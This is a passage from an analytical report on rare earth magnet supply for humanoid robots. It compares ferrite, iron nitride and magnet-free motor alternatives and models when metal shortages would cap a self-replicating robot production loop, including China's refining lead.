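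Alden nevertheless estimates that the motor would be only about 30 per cent heavier for the same torque. Designers can get close to that figure by guiding the flux from large magnets through iron and by using reluctance torque, which comes from the shape of the rotor's steel. Slots in the steel make it carry flux more easily in one direction than another, so the stator's field pulls the rotor into line even without magnets.

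Car motors provide the best evidence that ferrite magnets can replace rare earth magnets. The Japanese parts maker Astemo has built a 180 kW motor that uses ferrite magnets and reluctance torque, and Electric Motor Engineering reports that it is about 30 per cent larger than a conventional motor. Astemo pairs it with a 135 kW auxiliary motor that wastes no energy when the car coasts, according to Drives & Controls (2026). Magnetics Magazine's *Proterial Builds Ferrite-Magnet Motor Prototype, Adds AI to Its Toolkit* reports that Proterial, formerly Hitachi Metals, has tested a ferrite prototype at more than 100 kW.

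These results don't carry over directly to robots. Power is torque times speed, so a car motor can make up for low torque by spinning faster. A robot's knee often pushes slowly or holds still, and a ferrite motor then needs more current and produces more heat than a rare earth motor. The 30 per cent figure is plausible for a robot, but nobody seems to have confirmed it by testing a joint motor on a bench.

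If motors with fewer or no rare earths are 30 per cent heavier, a humanoid could carry the extra weight. Actuators make up about 54 per cent of a typical humanoid's weight, or 32 kg of a 60 kg robot. If motors account for half of that (an assumption), the increase is about 5 kg, roughly what switching to a cobalt-free battery adds. Extra weight matters least at the hips and waist, because the robot doesn't have to swing it at the end of a limb.

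Fingers have little room for larger motors. Designers can move the motors to the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, or keep NdFeB in the hands, which contain only a small share of the robot's magnets. The table uses the robot with 3.25 kg of magnets, including 0.25 kg in its hands. The middle row assumes that 2 kg of the remaining 3 kg is in the hips, knees and waist.

| Design | NdFeB left | NdPr | Dysprosium | Saving |
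|---|---|---|---|---|
| NdFeB everywhere | 3.25 kg | 918 g | 57 g | none |
| Ferrite in hips, knees and waist | 1.25 kg | 353 g | 22 g | 62% |
| Ferrite everywhere except the hands | 0.25 kg | 71 g | 4 g | 92% |

Using ferrite magnets everywhere except the hands would save about 850 g of NdPr and 53 g of dysprosium per robot. The metal in one ordinary humanoid would then be enough for 13 of these robots, although a fixed saving per robot only delays a shortage if production keeps doubling. The middle design is easier to build, and the same amount of metal would still be enough for 2.6 robots.

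### Iron nitride and samarium

Iron nitride, a compound of iron and nitrogen, is the new magnet material closest to mass production. Its magnetisation is strong but its coercivity is low, and it breaks down at a few hundred degrees, so manufacturers can't sinter it as they do NdFeB. Niron Magnetics, an American manufacturer of iron nitride magnets, already sells them for uses including cars and consumer electronics, according to *Niron Magnetics announces $1.8B investment in Alabama, creating 700 jobs* (Sell, 2026).

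Niron's factories are still small or unbuilt. A plant in Minnesota with a capacity of up to 1,500 tons a year is due to open in 2027, and workers put up the first steel of its largest building in September 2026 (Judd, 2026, *Niron Magnetics Raises First Steel at Sartell Plant*). In November the company announced a 10,000-ton plant in Alabama. Construction is due to start in 2028 and production in 2029, according to Investing News Network's *Niron Magnetics to Build US$1.8 Billion Alabama Plant* (2026). If iron nitride could replace NdFeB kilogram for kilogram, that plant could supply about 3 million humanoids a year.

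Iron nitride needs no new mine or separation plant, so it avoids the slowest part of the rare earth supply chain. The Alabama campus would cost about $180,000 for each ton of yearly capacity. Based on the IEA's capital cost figures, the mines and refineries needed for a tonne of NdFeB capacity cost about $490,000, excluding the magnet factory. Iron nitride would lose this cost advantage if robots needed nearly three times as much of it as NdFeB.

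Low coercivity is a serious weakness in a robot joint, because a sudden high current, such as during a jump or a stumble, could partly demagnetise the motor. Some designers try to make use of low coercivity in variable flux motors, where pulses of current strengthen or weaken the magnets while the motor runs, so magnets that are easy to remagnetise are useful. Kesten, Brodatzki and Doppelbauer study motors of this kind with both ferrite and iron nitride magnets in *Considerations on Iron Nitride Enabled Rare Earth Free Hybrid Variable Flux Machines*. EV Engineering & Infrastructure reports that Niron and the motorcycle maker MATTER are evaluating a prototype of such a motor. Weakening the magnets helps a vehicle at high speed, but a robot joint would benefit less because it seldom runs fast for long.

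Niron and the motor company Bimotal have come closest to a robot application. In January 2026 they showed prototype motors for vehicles and robot actuators, according to S&P Global's *CES 2026*. The companies have not published figures for continuous torque, weight and resistance to demagnetisation, so outsiders cannot judge how well these motors would work in a robot's knee or shoulder.

Samarium-cobalt magnets are strong enough for robot joints and avoid neodymium and dysprosium, but samarium is itself a rare earth. It makes up about a third of the magnets' weight but only about 1 per cent of the rare earths in bastnaesite ore, far less than neodymium and praseodymium. Samarium-cobalt magnets could therefore be used in some robots but could not replace neodymium magnets in hundreds of millions of them.

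Samarium iron nitride magnets need less samarium than samarium-cobalt magnets and no cobalt, and in theory they are nearly as strong as NdFeB. The compound breaks down at temperatures lower than sintering requires, so manufacturers usually mix the powder with plastic, which dilutes the magnetic material. China also controls exports of samarium, so switching to either type of samarium magnet would not avoid export licensing.

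### Motors without magnets, joints without motors

Three common types of motor need no permanent magnets.

| Motor | How the rotor produces torque | Main drawback in a robot joint |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | The stator's field induces currents in the rotor | The rotor heats up too, even when the joint holds still |
| Wound-field | A coil on the rotor acts as an electromagnet | The coil needs its own power supply and produces heat |
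| Reluctance | Shaped steel lines up with the stator's field | Torque is low for the motor's size and varies as it turns |

All three also need extra current to hold a joint still, and Adamas Intelligence notes that induction and wound-field motors would increase copper demand.

Developers of magnet-free motors are mainly targeting vehicles and industrial machines. Emil Motors has built a full-size, disc-shaped induction motor, and everything PE's *Emil Motors Validates Magnet-Free Drive Prototype* reports that its temperature stayed stable during a 16-minute run at high power. The prototype's temporary windings prevented tests at some of the highest loads. The stable temperature is encouraging for a motor that spins, but it doesn't show that such a motor could hold a robot's knee bent without overheating.

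Motors without magnets could still help robot makers if carmakers and other industries used them, leaving more rare earths for robots. Using weaker magnets in other products would also help. Granados-Miralles and Jenuš point out that many products contain NdFeB without needing its full strength, because the next-best magnets are so much weaker. A fifth of the NdPr used in small motors and electronics would be enough for more than 9 million humanoids a year.

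Hydraulic joints need no motors of their own, because a pump pushes oil into cylinders that move the limbs. Boston Dynamics used this system in its earlier Atlas robot, which could run and do backflips, and replaced that robot with an electric version in 2024. The pump still needs a motor, but that motor never has to hold a joint in position, so it could be an induction or reluctance type.

Hydraulics are strong but bulky. *Development of Bidirectional Series Elastic Actuator with Torsion Coil Spring* (2024), a paper on a small humanoid, attributes the bulk to the cylinders, pump and oil tank. Hydraulics can also leak, and they waste energy when valves throttle the oil. Air-driven artificial muscles avoid oil but need a compressor and are hard to control precisely. Hydraulics are a proven way to power an athletic humanoid without magnets in its joints, but they probably can't power a cheap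 one all day on a battery.

### Searching for new magnets by computer

A better magnet without rare earths would remove most of these compromises. Researchers used to need two or three years to investigate one family of compounds, according to *Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery of rare-earth-free permanent magnets* (Jami, Bhagat and Bhattacharya, 2025). The paper's computer search began with about 20,000 two-element compounds in a public database.

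Excluding compounds that contain rare earths or other unsuitable elements reduced the list to 8,372. The researchers then kept only hexagonal and tetragonal crystals, which are more likely to hold their magnetism along one axis. Filtering for magnetisation, stability and cost left 56 compounds. The researchers used quantum-mechanical calculations to narrow these to ten. After checking the literature, they were left with two that nobody had proposed as magnets before: a zinc-iron compound, ZnFe, and an iron nitride, Fe₈N.

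The table compares them with existing materials. The hardness parameter measures how firmly a crystal holds its magnetism relative to how strong that magnetism is. A material with a value of 1 or above can resist its own demagnetising field in any shape. The values for NdFeB and ferrite come from applying the same formulas to data from Granados-Miralles and Jenuš.

| Material | Magnetisation (T) | Theoretical maximum energy product (kJ/m³) | Hardness parameter |
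|---|---|---|---|
| NdFeB (main crystal) | 1.61 | 516 | 1.5 |
| Fe₈N (predicted) | 1.21 | 291 | 0.70 |
| ZnFe (predicted) | 1.15 | 263 | 0.84 |
| Strontium ferrite | 0.48 | 46 | 1.4 |

In theory, the two new compounds, ZnFe and Fe₈N, could each be about six times as strong as ferrite. But both have a hardness parameter below 1, which is a particular problem in the thin magnets of robot motors, where the demagnetising field is strongest. Both also fall short of the researchers' threshold for how firmly a strong magnet should hold its magnetism, which is 1 MJ/m³. ZnFe reaches 0.75 MJ/m³ and Fe₈N reaches 0.57 MJ/m³.

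The predictions are for perfect crystals, but a useful magnet also needs the right grain structure. Even NdFeB reaches only about a sixth of its theoretical coercivity without dysprosium. The search also covered only two-element compounds, so it would have missed a three-element material like NdFeB even if it had allowed rare earths. Jami and colleagues list several earlier searches, one of which found four candidates among more than a million database entries. Better computers and AI can produce lists of candidates faster, but someone still has to make each compound, turn it into a magnet and test it in a hot motor.

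### Do manufacturers actually switch?

Japan offers the best evidence that users can adapt. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and industry worked together to use less of them, and the IEA reports that the country's total demand fell to 30 per cent below its 2010 level. The IEA credits these policies, but some of the fall may have come from production moving abroad, since Japan's share of world magnet production also shrank. The figure covers all rare earths, including those for glass and catalysts, so demand for magnet metals may have fallen by a different amount.

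Makers of factory robots are also using less magnet material. SMM's forecasts for China imply about 5 per cent less magnet per industrial robot in 2026 than in 2025. At that rate, magnet use per robot would halve in about 13 years. SMM attributes the fall to competition on cost and worries about volatile rare earth prices. In response, manufacturers have redesigned their motors, and have improved their control software or tried other materials. The magnet weights in SMM's model look too high, so the direction of the forecast is more reliable than the size of the fall.

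Export controls also worry chipmakers. In October 2026 Reuters reported that TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, had asked suppliers about motors without rare earths for its factory automation equipment, according to China Economic Review's *TSMC seeks alternative to rare earths* (2026). The talks were at an early stage and had not led to large-scale adoption, according to Newtalk's *路透：台積電探尋稀土零組件替代方案 防中國管制衝擊* (2026). TSMC's suppliers have an easier task than robot makers because a machine fixed to a factory floor can use a heavier motor far more easily than a humanoid can.

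Most robot makers still choose NdFeB because it gives the most torque for its weight and costs little compared with the rest of the robot. ASME's *Magnets Make the Motor* reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States made ferrite magnets for $3 a pound, compared with $90 for magnets with neodymium and dysprosium. Even at $90 a pound, a humanoid's 3.25 kg of magnets would cost about $650, or 3 per cent of a $20,000 robot. Ferrite magnets would save most of that, but few makers would accept the extra 5 kg.

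If NdPr oxide rose to ten times its mid-2026 price, using ferrite magnets in every joint except the hands would save about $1,200 per robot. That saving might then be worth the extra weight in a warehouse robot that works near a charger.

Chinese companies have little reason to reduce their use of rare earth magnets at present prices. Makers elsewhere have more reason to develop a ferrite or highly geared version before they need it, because changing the motor also requires new tests, new control software and often a redesigned limb.

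## Could metal supply keep pace with robots that build robots?

If robots built more robots and production doubled every year, metal supply would have to double every year too. After about ten doublings from 100,000 humanoids a year, robot production would need all the magnet rare earths the world now sells annually. If supply kept doubling once a decade, as it has recently, robots would reach that limit only about a year later. Robot makers could afford far higher metal prices, but new mines and refineries take years to build. A country without access to Chinese refineries would run short several doublings earlier than the world as a whole.

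### How robots could build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a loop in which robots and automated factories make more robots and factories. A large set of different machines would together make every part of a robot, as well as the machines that make those parts, so no single robot would copy itself. A complete set would have to include mines, refineries and magnet factories.

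Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up in three stages. At first, AI systems would direct human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold. That figure combines gains from more productive workers (2x), better-run firms (3x) and people moving from office jobs to manual work (2x). Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots. Eventually, very small machines could build things almost atom by atom. Magnet metals matter most in the second stage, when robot factories would start out with motors like today's.

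The loop of robots building robots depends on AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Davidson and Hadshar describe their note as rough and ask for feedback on its methods.

### Doubling in about a year

The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if robots built robots, assuming today's machines and plenty of cheap AI to run them.

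One method compares the yearly output of factories with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital:

$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion a year = 2.1 years

If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

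The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and produced twice as much per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would repay its cost in five months. But a growing loop of robots building robots would need new factories instead of rented space in old ones, and building quickly costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. The estimate falls to about a year if AI also does the engineering and office work that now adds to a robot's cost.

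Both methods need a large productivity gain from AI to reach a doubling time of one year, and nobody has measured that gain. Davidson and Hadshar's appendix concludes with a more cautious estimate of "a few years" for the initial doubling time.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure with much more detailed data. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each needs to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output went into more machines. With factories running day and night, and with allowances for construction delays and costlier mining, the economy would double in about 14 months. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial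 Explosion*).

Growth could also accelerate. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can turn out twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. In many industries, costs fall by a predictable share each time total production doubles. Forethought lists estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve the cost: 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips were an exception, needing only 0.2. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar expect the figure to be between 1 and 5.

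Shorter doubling times would bring a metal shortage forward. If the first doubling takes a year, and doubling time falls in proportion to costs, which halve every three doublings, then ten doublings take 5.4 years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125). They take about two years if costs halve with every doubling, and 7.5 years if costs halve every five doublings.

### Does the estimate include the metal?

Davidson and Hadshar calculate the growth rate while "ignoring resource constraints for simplicity". In a footnote they call resource limits an important subject for further research but guess that these limits won't hold back the loop of robots building robots. They point out that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, replaced them or got better at mining. The human body also shows that a machine can do skilled physical work with common elements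 such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen.

They therefore treat energy as the final limit and calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoids. With today's magnets, those robots would need 92 billion t of NdPr, about 5,000 to 8,000 times the amount in today's reserves. The energy limit is relevant only if robots have a different kind of actuator by then. Muscle is one such actuator, but no manufacturer yet makes an artificial equivalent that could replace a humanoid's motors.

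In the online comments on the note, a reader objected that robot factories need materials to make robots. Demand on that scale would raise the prices of energy and raw materials, and a new mine can take more than a decade to go from exploration to a decision to build. A co-author replied that the estimate already includes the cost of resources. A dollar of capital can produce value by mining ore as well as by assembling robots, so the calculation covers an economy that mines its own materials.

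The reply works for the cost of metal but not for its timing. Money values can be added together and averaged, but a factory can't use extra steel in place of missing neodymium. With today's designs:

Robots a year = factory capacity or NdPr supply / 0.92 kg, whichever is smaller

Suppose 99 per cent of the loop's capital takes one year to build, and the other 1 per cent, the mines and refineries for magnet metals, takes eight. The average build time is 1.07 years, so the estimated doubling time would hardly change. But once the existing metal ran out, robot production could not grow until the new mines opened.

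The same author argued that long mine construction times need not slow the growth of robot production, because companies can start more mines at once. If a mine takes three years to build and robot production doubles every year, they can start enough mines now to supply eight times today's output. This is possible in principle, but the cost rises steeply with the build time. The table uses the IEA-based estimate of about $1,600 of mine and refinery capital for each humanoid of yearly output, and a robot price of $20,000. It assumes that robots already use all the existing supply and that companies pay for each project when they start it.

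| Build time | Capacity to start this year, compared with current robot output | Cost, compared with this year's robot sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 times | 8% |
| 3 years | 4 times | 32% |
| 5 years | 16 times | 128% |
| 8 years | 128 times | 10 times |

A three-year build time for mines would therefore be expensive but manageable. With an eight-year build time, robot sales could not pay for the mines, and investors would have to fund capacity for a market 256 times its current size.

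Binder's tables are a better test of the objection because they separate industries, and they suggest that costlier mining would slow growth only slightly. Multiplying the capital needed for iron, gold, silver and other ores by ten lengthens the doubling time only from about 10.6 to 11.7 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that each tonne of dysprosium would need about seven times as much mining capital in an economy ten times the present size. Miners would have to dig up 50 to 100 times the weight of the dysprosium they wanted and store or discard most of the rest. Even if the price also rose sevenfold, the dysprosium in a humanoid would cost only about $110.

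But 398 industries are still too few to show a shortage of one metal. Rare earth mining is grouped with "other" ores and is too small to stand out among them. When a reader asked about computer chips in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder conceded that he could have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector". A dysprosium bottleneck would be even easier to miss, because yearly sales of dysprosium are tiny compared with those of chips. The estimate for dysprosium also assumes that mining grows in step with the economy, whereas humanoid production would have to grow about a thousandfold to use today's whole supply.

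### Ten doublings from 100,000 robots

A simple model shows when the metal would run short. Suppose manufacturers make 100,000 humanoids in the starting year, slightly more than most forecasts for 2026, and double their output every year. The magnet rare earths sold in 2024 would be enough for 83 to 95 million humanoids a year, depending on which metal ran out first. Taking 89 million as the middle:

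log₂(89 million / 100,000) = 9.8 doublings

Output would pass that level in the tenth year, when it would reach 102 million. Large errors in the starting figures make little difference to the timing. If a robot needs twice as much metal as Alden estimates, output would reach the limit one year earlier, and if it needs half as much, one year later.

Other parts would run short before metals do. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, compares the number of parts in a humanoid with current world production of those parts. The table puts two of the report's limits beside the limits from metal supply. Each row assumes that humanoids get the entire supply.

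| What runs short | Humanoids a year | Doublings from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision gearboxes | 500,000 | 2.3 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 5.5 |
| NdPr refined outside China | about 10 million | 6.6 |
| Dysprosium and terbium, worldwide | 83 million | 9.7 |
| NdPr, worldwide | 95 million | 9.9 |

Gearboxes are the tightest limit on robot production now, but probably not the most lasting one. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise gearbox production 10 to 30 times by 2030, since making gearboxes needs neither clean rooms nor extreme precision. A new robot factory in China can open in under a year. Mines and refineries can't expand that fast, so metal supply could become the tighter limit, even though it constrains production less than gearboxes do today.

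Growth in metal supply helps only if it comes close to the growth in robots. If supply doubles every ten years, it gains a tenth of a doubling for every doubling of robot output:

9.8 / (1 − 1/10) = 10.9 years

| Growth in metal supply | Years until robots use it all | Humanoids a year at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 89 million |
| Doubles every ten years | 10.9 | 190 million |
| 22% a year, like China's mining quota from 2020 to 2023 | 13.7 | 1.4 billion |
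| Doubles every two years | 19.6 | 80 billion |
| Doubles every year | Never | No limit from yearly supply |

The 80 billion robots in the fourth row are unrealistic because the total amount of ore would limit production before then. Today's reserves hold enough NdPr for about 16 or 17 doublings, and the heavy rare earths might run out a doubling or two sooner. Reserves would grow if companies explored more, but a hundredfold increase would add fewer than seven doublings.

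After reaching the limit, production would continue to grow, but only as fast as metal supply. Output that had doubled every year might then double every ten years. Growth would slow very sharply, but production would already be high. By the end of the tenth year, manufacturers would have built about 205 million robots. If each did the work of six people, as Forethought assumes, together they would do the work of more than 1.2 billion people.

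Using less metal in each robot raises the limit just as finding more metal does. Cutting the amount by a factor of k lets the number of robots double log₂(k) more times. Switching from low to high gear ratios, which could cut magnets from 4.5 to 2 kg per robot, adds 1.2 doublings. Using ferrite magnets in the hips, knees and waist adds 1.4, and using them everywhere except the hands adds 3.7. Only motors without rare earths would remove this limit.

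The loop might also need fewer humanoids than the model assumes. Forethought and Binder both expect many of the workers to be other machines, such as fixed factory arms and self-driving excavators. Fixed arms can use heavier motors without rare earths, so designers could save the rare earths for robots that walk.

Yearly sales of electric cars doubled almost six times in about a decade, while supply of the magnet rare earths doubled only once. Sales could grow faster than supply because the cars used only a tiny share of the metal at first. They now take nearly a third of the heavy rare earths, so they could not repeat that growth without much more metal. Humanoids also use a tiny share today, and that advantage would last for ten doublings.

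Binder's own projection would use up the metal supply sooner. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from today's economy to one that builds mostly machines. Energy production, the slowest of the essential industries to grow, takes about four years to double, but the robot population passes 20 million in about the fourth year and then doubles roughly every year. At that rate, robots building robots would add about 80 million more in the seventh year. If these were humanoids with today's magnets, they would need nearly all of the world's present metal supply.

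### Which delays could robots shorten?

Hundreds of millions of robots would provide plenty of labour for mining and refining, and they could also make drills, furnaces and presses. But a typical rare earth mine takes eight years to develop, with many kinds of delay, and more workers would shorten only some of them.

| Delay | Could more labour and better planning shorten it? | What would remain |
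|---|---|---|
| Mapping a deposit | Yes, by drilling many holes at once | Testing how to process the ore |
| Waiting for equipment | Yes, by building more of it | The time needed to make each machine |
| Construction | Yes, by working day and night | Concrete and furnace linings have to harden |
| Tuning a refinery | Partly, with better data and control | Disturbances take time to pass through linked tanks |
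| Approving magnets | Mostly, if the robot maker also makes the magnets | Tests under heat and load |
| Finding investors and customers | Yes, if one owner plans the whole chain | The risk that demand never comes |
| Permits and local consent | Only if governments and residents agree | Court cases and protests |
| Export licences | No | Decisions by a foreign government |

The clearest time savings are in construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could put up large industrial buildings in three to six months. A rare earth refinery is harder to speed up because its operators still have to tune it after construction. MP Materials was still below its planned output about three years after it first separated NdPr.

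The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how much delays matter when growth is fast. In its simplest model, new capital starts to produce only after a delay of L years. If the economy would double in one year without any delay, its actual doubling time T is given by:

T × log₂(T) = L

The doubling time is two years with a two-year delay and four years with an eight-year delay. This model applies the delay to all capital. If only mines and refineries were slow, the loop could double faster with enough advance planning, but this would incur the costs in the earlier table.

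In the full calculation, Binder assumes that AI removes all the time spent on regulation, and he leaves out the time customers spend queuing for equipment. This makes sense for estimating the fastest possible growth, but it excludes much of what now delays rare earth projects, such as the long waits for magnet-making equipment and the court cases over Lynas's refinery in Malaysia.

Responding to worries about regulation, Binder says that if one US state bans robots, the factories will move to another. Mines, however, can move only to places with ore. Companies could look for deposits in the many countries with looser rules, but they would have to map and test any new deposit. Refineries can move more easily, since rare earth concentrate is cheap to ship.

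The United States faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when it lost most of its natural rubber supply and had to make synthetic rubber instead. Denain and Rivière find that output grew about 4.7-fold a year, but that building the industry from almost nothing still took four years, even with huge government funding. A rare earth programme with the same urgency could probably beat the present eight-year average. But if robots building robots doubled their production every year, it would grow sixteenfold in four years.

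### Could robot makers simply pay more?

Economists have good reason to doubt that a cheap ingredient could stop a valuable product from being made. The NdPr oxide in a humanoid costs about $130, well under 1 per cent of a $20,000 robot. Similarly, tripling rare earth prices would raise the cost of a car by 0.1 per cent, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

A robot that could replace human workers would justify much higher metal prices. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. It does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Its owner could pay another $30,000 for the NdPr, more than 200 times the present price, and recover that in six more weeks.

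The market for magnet rare earths is also small, with yearly sales of about $6.4 billion. Ten million humanoids at $20,000 each would bring in about 30 times as much. Their makers could outbid nearly every other user and still pay for new mines. Binder adds that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of US output, so even large increases in its cost would slow the economy only slightly.

Outbidding other users would give robot makers a one-time gain. If they could get a tenth of the world's metal without outbidding anyone, buying the other nine tenths would add 3.3 doublings. The ten-doubling limit already includes that gain, because it assumes that no other industry gets any metal. The machine tools, vehicles and wind turbines in the loop would also need magnets, leaving less metal for the robots.

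High prices would also encourage substitution. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the Industrial Revolution, points out that British land rents stayed almost flat after 1750 while population, wages and capital grew quickly. Coal kept land from becoming scarcer by taking over much of its role as a source of energy. Ferrite or iron nitride could similarly take over much of neodymium's role in magnets. This is the strongest reason to expect robots that build robots to get past a metal limit, but the switch from land to coal took decades. Robot makers would have to redesign and test their motors in a few years, preferably before the shortage began.

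New mines take too long to build for companies to wait until a shortage raises the price. In the model, robots run out of metal in the tenth year. If mines take eight years to build, companies have to start them in the second year, when manufacturers make only 400,000 humanoids and use less than 1 per cent of the metal. Robots would not yet be causing a shortage of NdPr, so its price would have no reason to rise. If robots cut the build time to three years, companies could wait until the seventh year, when manufacturers make 12.8 million humanoids and use about a seventh of the supply. By then the price would probably be rising fast.

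Investors could act earlier if they expected the loop to happen. A price guarantee like the Pentagon's for MP Materials, or advance orders from a rich robot maker, would lower their risk. But rising prices are not always enough to attract investment. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026) reports that critical mineral prices recovered in 2025 while investment fell by 9 per cent, partly because volatile prices and political tensions worried investors. One year without a robot boom is weak evidence of what investors would do if robots paid for themselves in weeks.

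### A world loop and a national one

The ten-doubling limit applies to a loop that can buy metal from anywhere. A country might have to run its own loop if China withheld exports or governments treated robot production as a matter of national security. Forethought warns that if growth were fast, a country with a lead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Binder similarly notes that when production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output.

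China's lead in metal is larger than that. It refines 91 per cent of the magnet rare earths, about ten times as much as everyone else together:

log₂(91 / 9) = 3.3 doublings

If two loops of robots building robots, one in China and one outside, started at the same size and grew at the same speed, the one outside would run out of refined metal about three years earlier. It would then be making about a tenth as many robots as the Chinese loop could eventually make. China's 94 per cent share of magnets gives it a lead of four doublings there. The Chinese loop would also start larger. By Zhang Feng's count, Chinese companies shipped more than 30 times as many humanoids as everyone else in the first half of 2026, a lead of about five doublings.

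Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation similarly concludes that if China tightened its export controls, robot production elsewhere could grow only as fast as mining and processing outside China. Heavy rare earths would be the first problem, since refineries outside China produce very little of them. Robot makers could use magnets without dysprosium, but these withstand less heat, so the motors would have to run cooler.

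Ore is less of an obstacle. The IEA puts US reserves at 1.9 million t of rare earth oxide. If all of it had the same mix as the ore at Mountain Pass, it would contain enough NdPr for about 280 million humanoids. Australia's 6.3 million t, with the mix at Mount Weld, would be enough for about 1.4 billion. Binder is therefore right that many countries have the raw materials for a huge industrial base, but they don't have enough plants to refine them.

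Stockpiles could cover part of the gap. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could stockpile a year's worth of their exposed imports of magnet rare earths for a net operating cost of about $200 million. That would protect carmakers well, because they use similar amounts from year to year. But if robots that build robots doubled their output every year, they would use twice as much in the second year, so a stock equal to the first year's use would last only about six months.

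China could not run the loop of robots building robots entirely alone, because its refineries get much of their dysprosium and terbium from Myanmar's clays, and fighting there has already cut off most of that supply once. But China has fewer of the delays that robots can't shorten, because it already has the refineries, the machine makers and the workers who know how to tune the plants. It also controls the export licences that others need. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial one. Mining is a plausible example, because such states can overrule local objections more easily. However, China closed many of its own clay mines over pollution and illegal digging, so its government doesn't always put output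 first.

Foreign companies can currently get around China's metal controls by buying finished robots, because the licence rules cover magnets but not robots. A country with capable AI but no refineries could use Chinese robots to build its own mines and refineries. Beijing could prevent this by adding robots to its control list, and it would have a strong reason to do so if robots became the main source of industrial growth.

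The other way is to use less metal. Using ferrite magnets everywhere except in the robots' hands would add 3.7 doublings, slightly more than China's lead of 3.3 doublings in refining. Chinese companies could make the same change and restore their lead. Companies elsewhere would also have to start early, since a robot-building loop that doubled every year would use up their metal within seven years.
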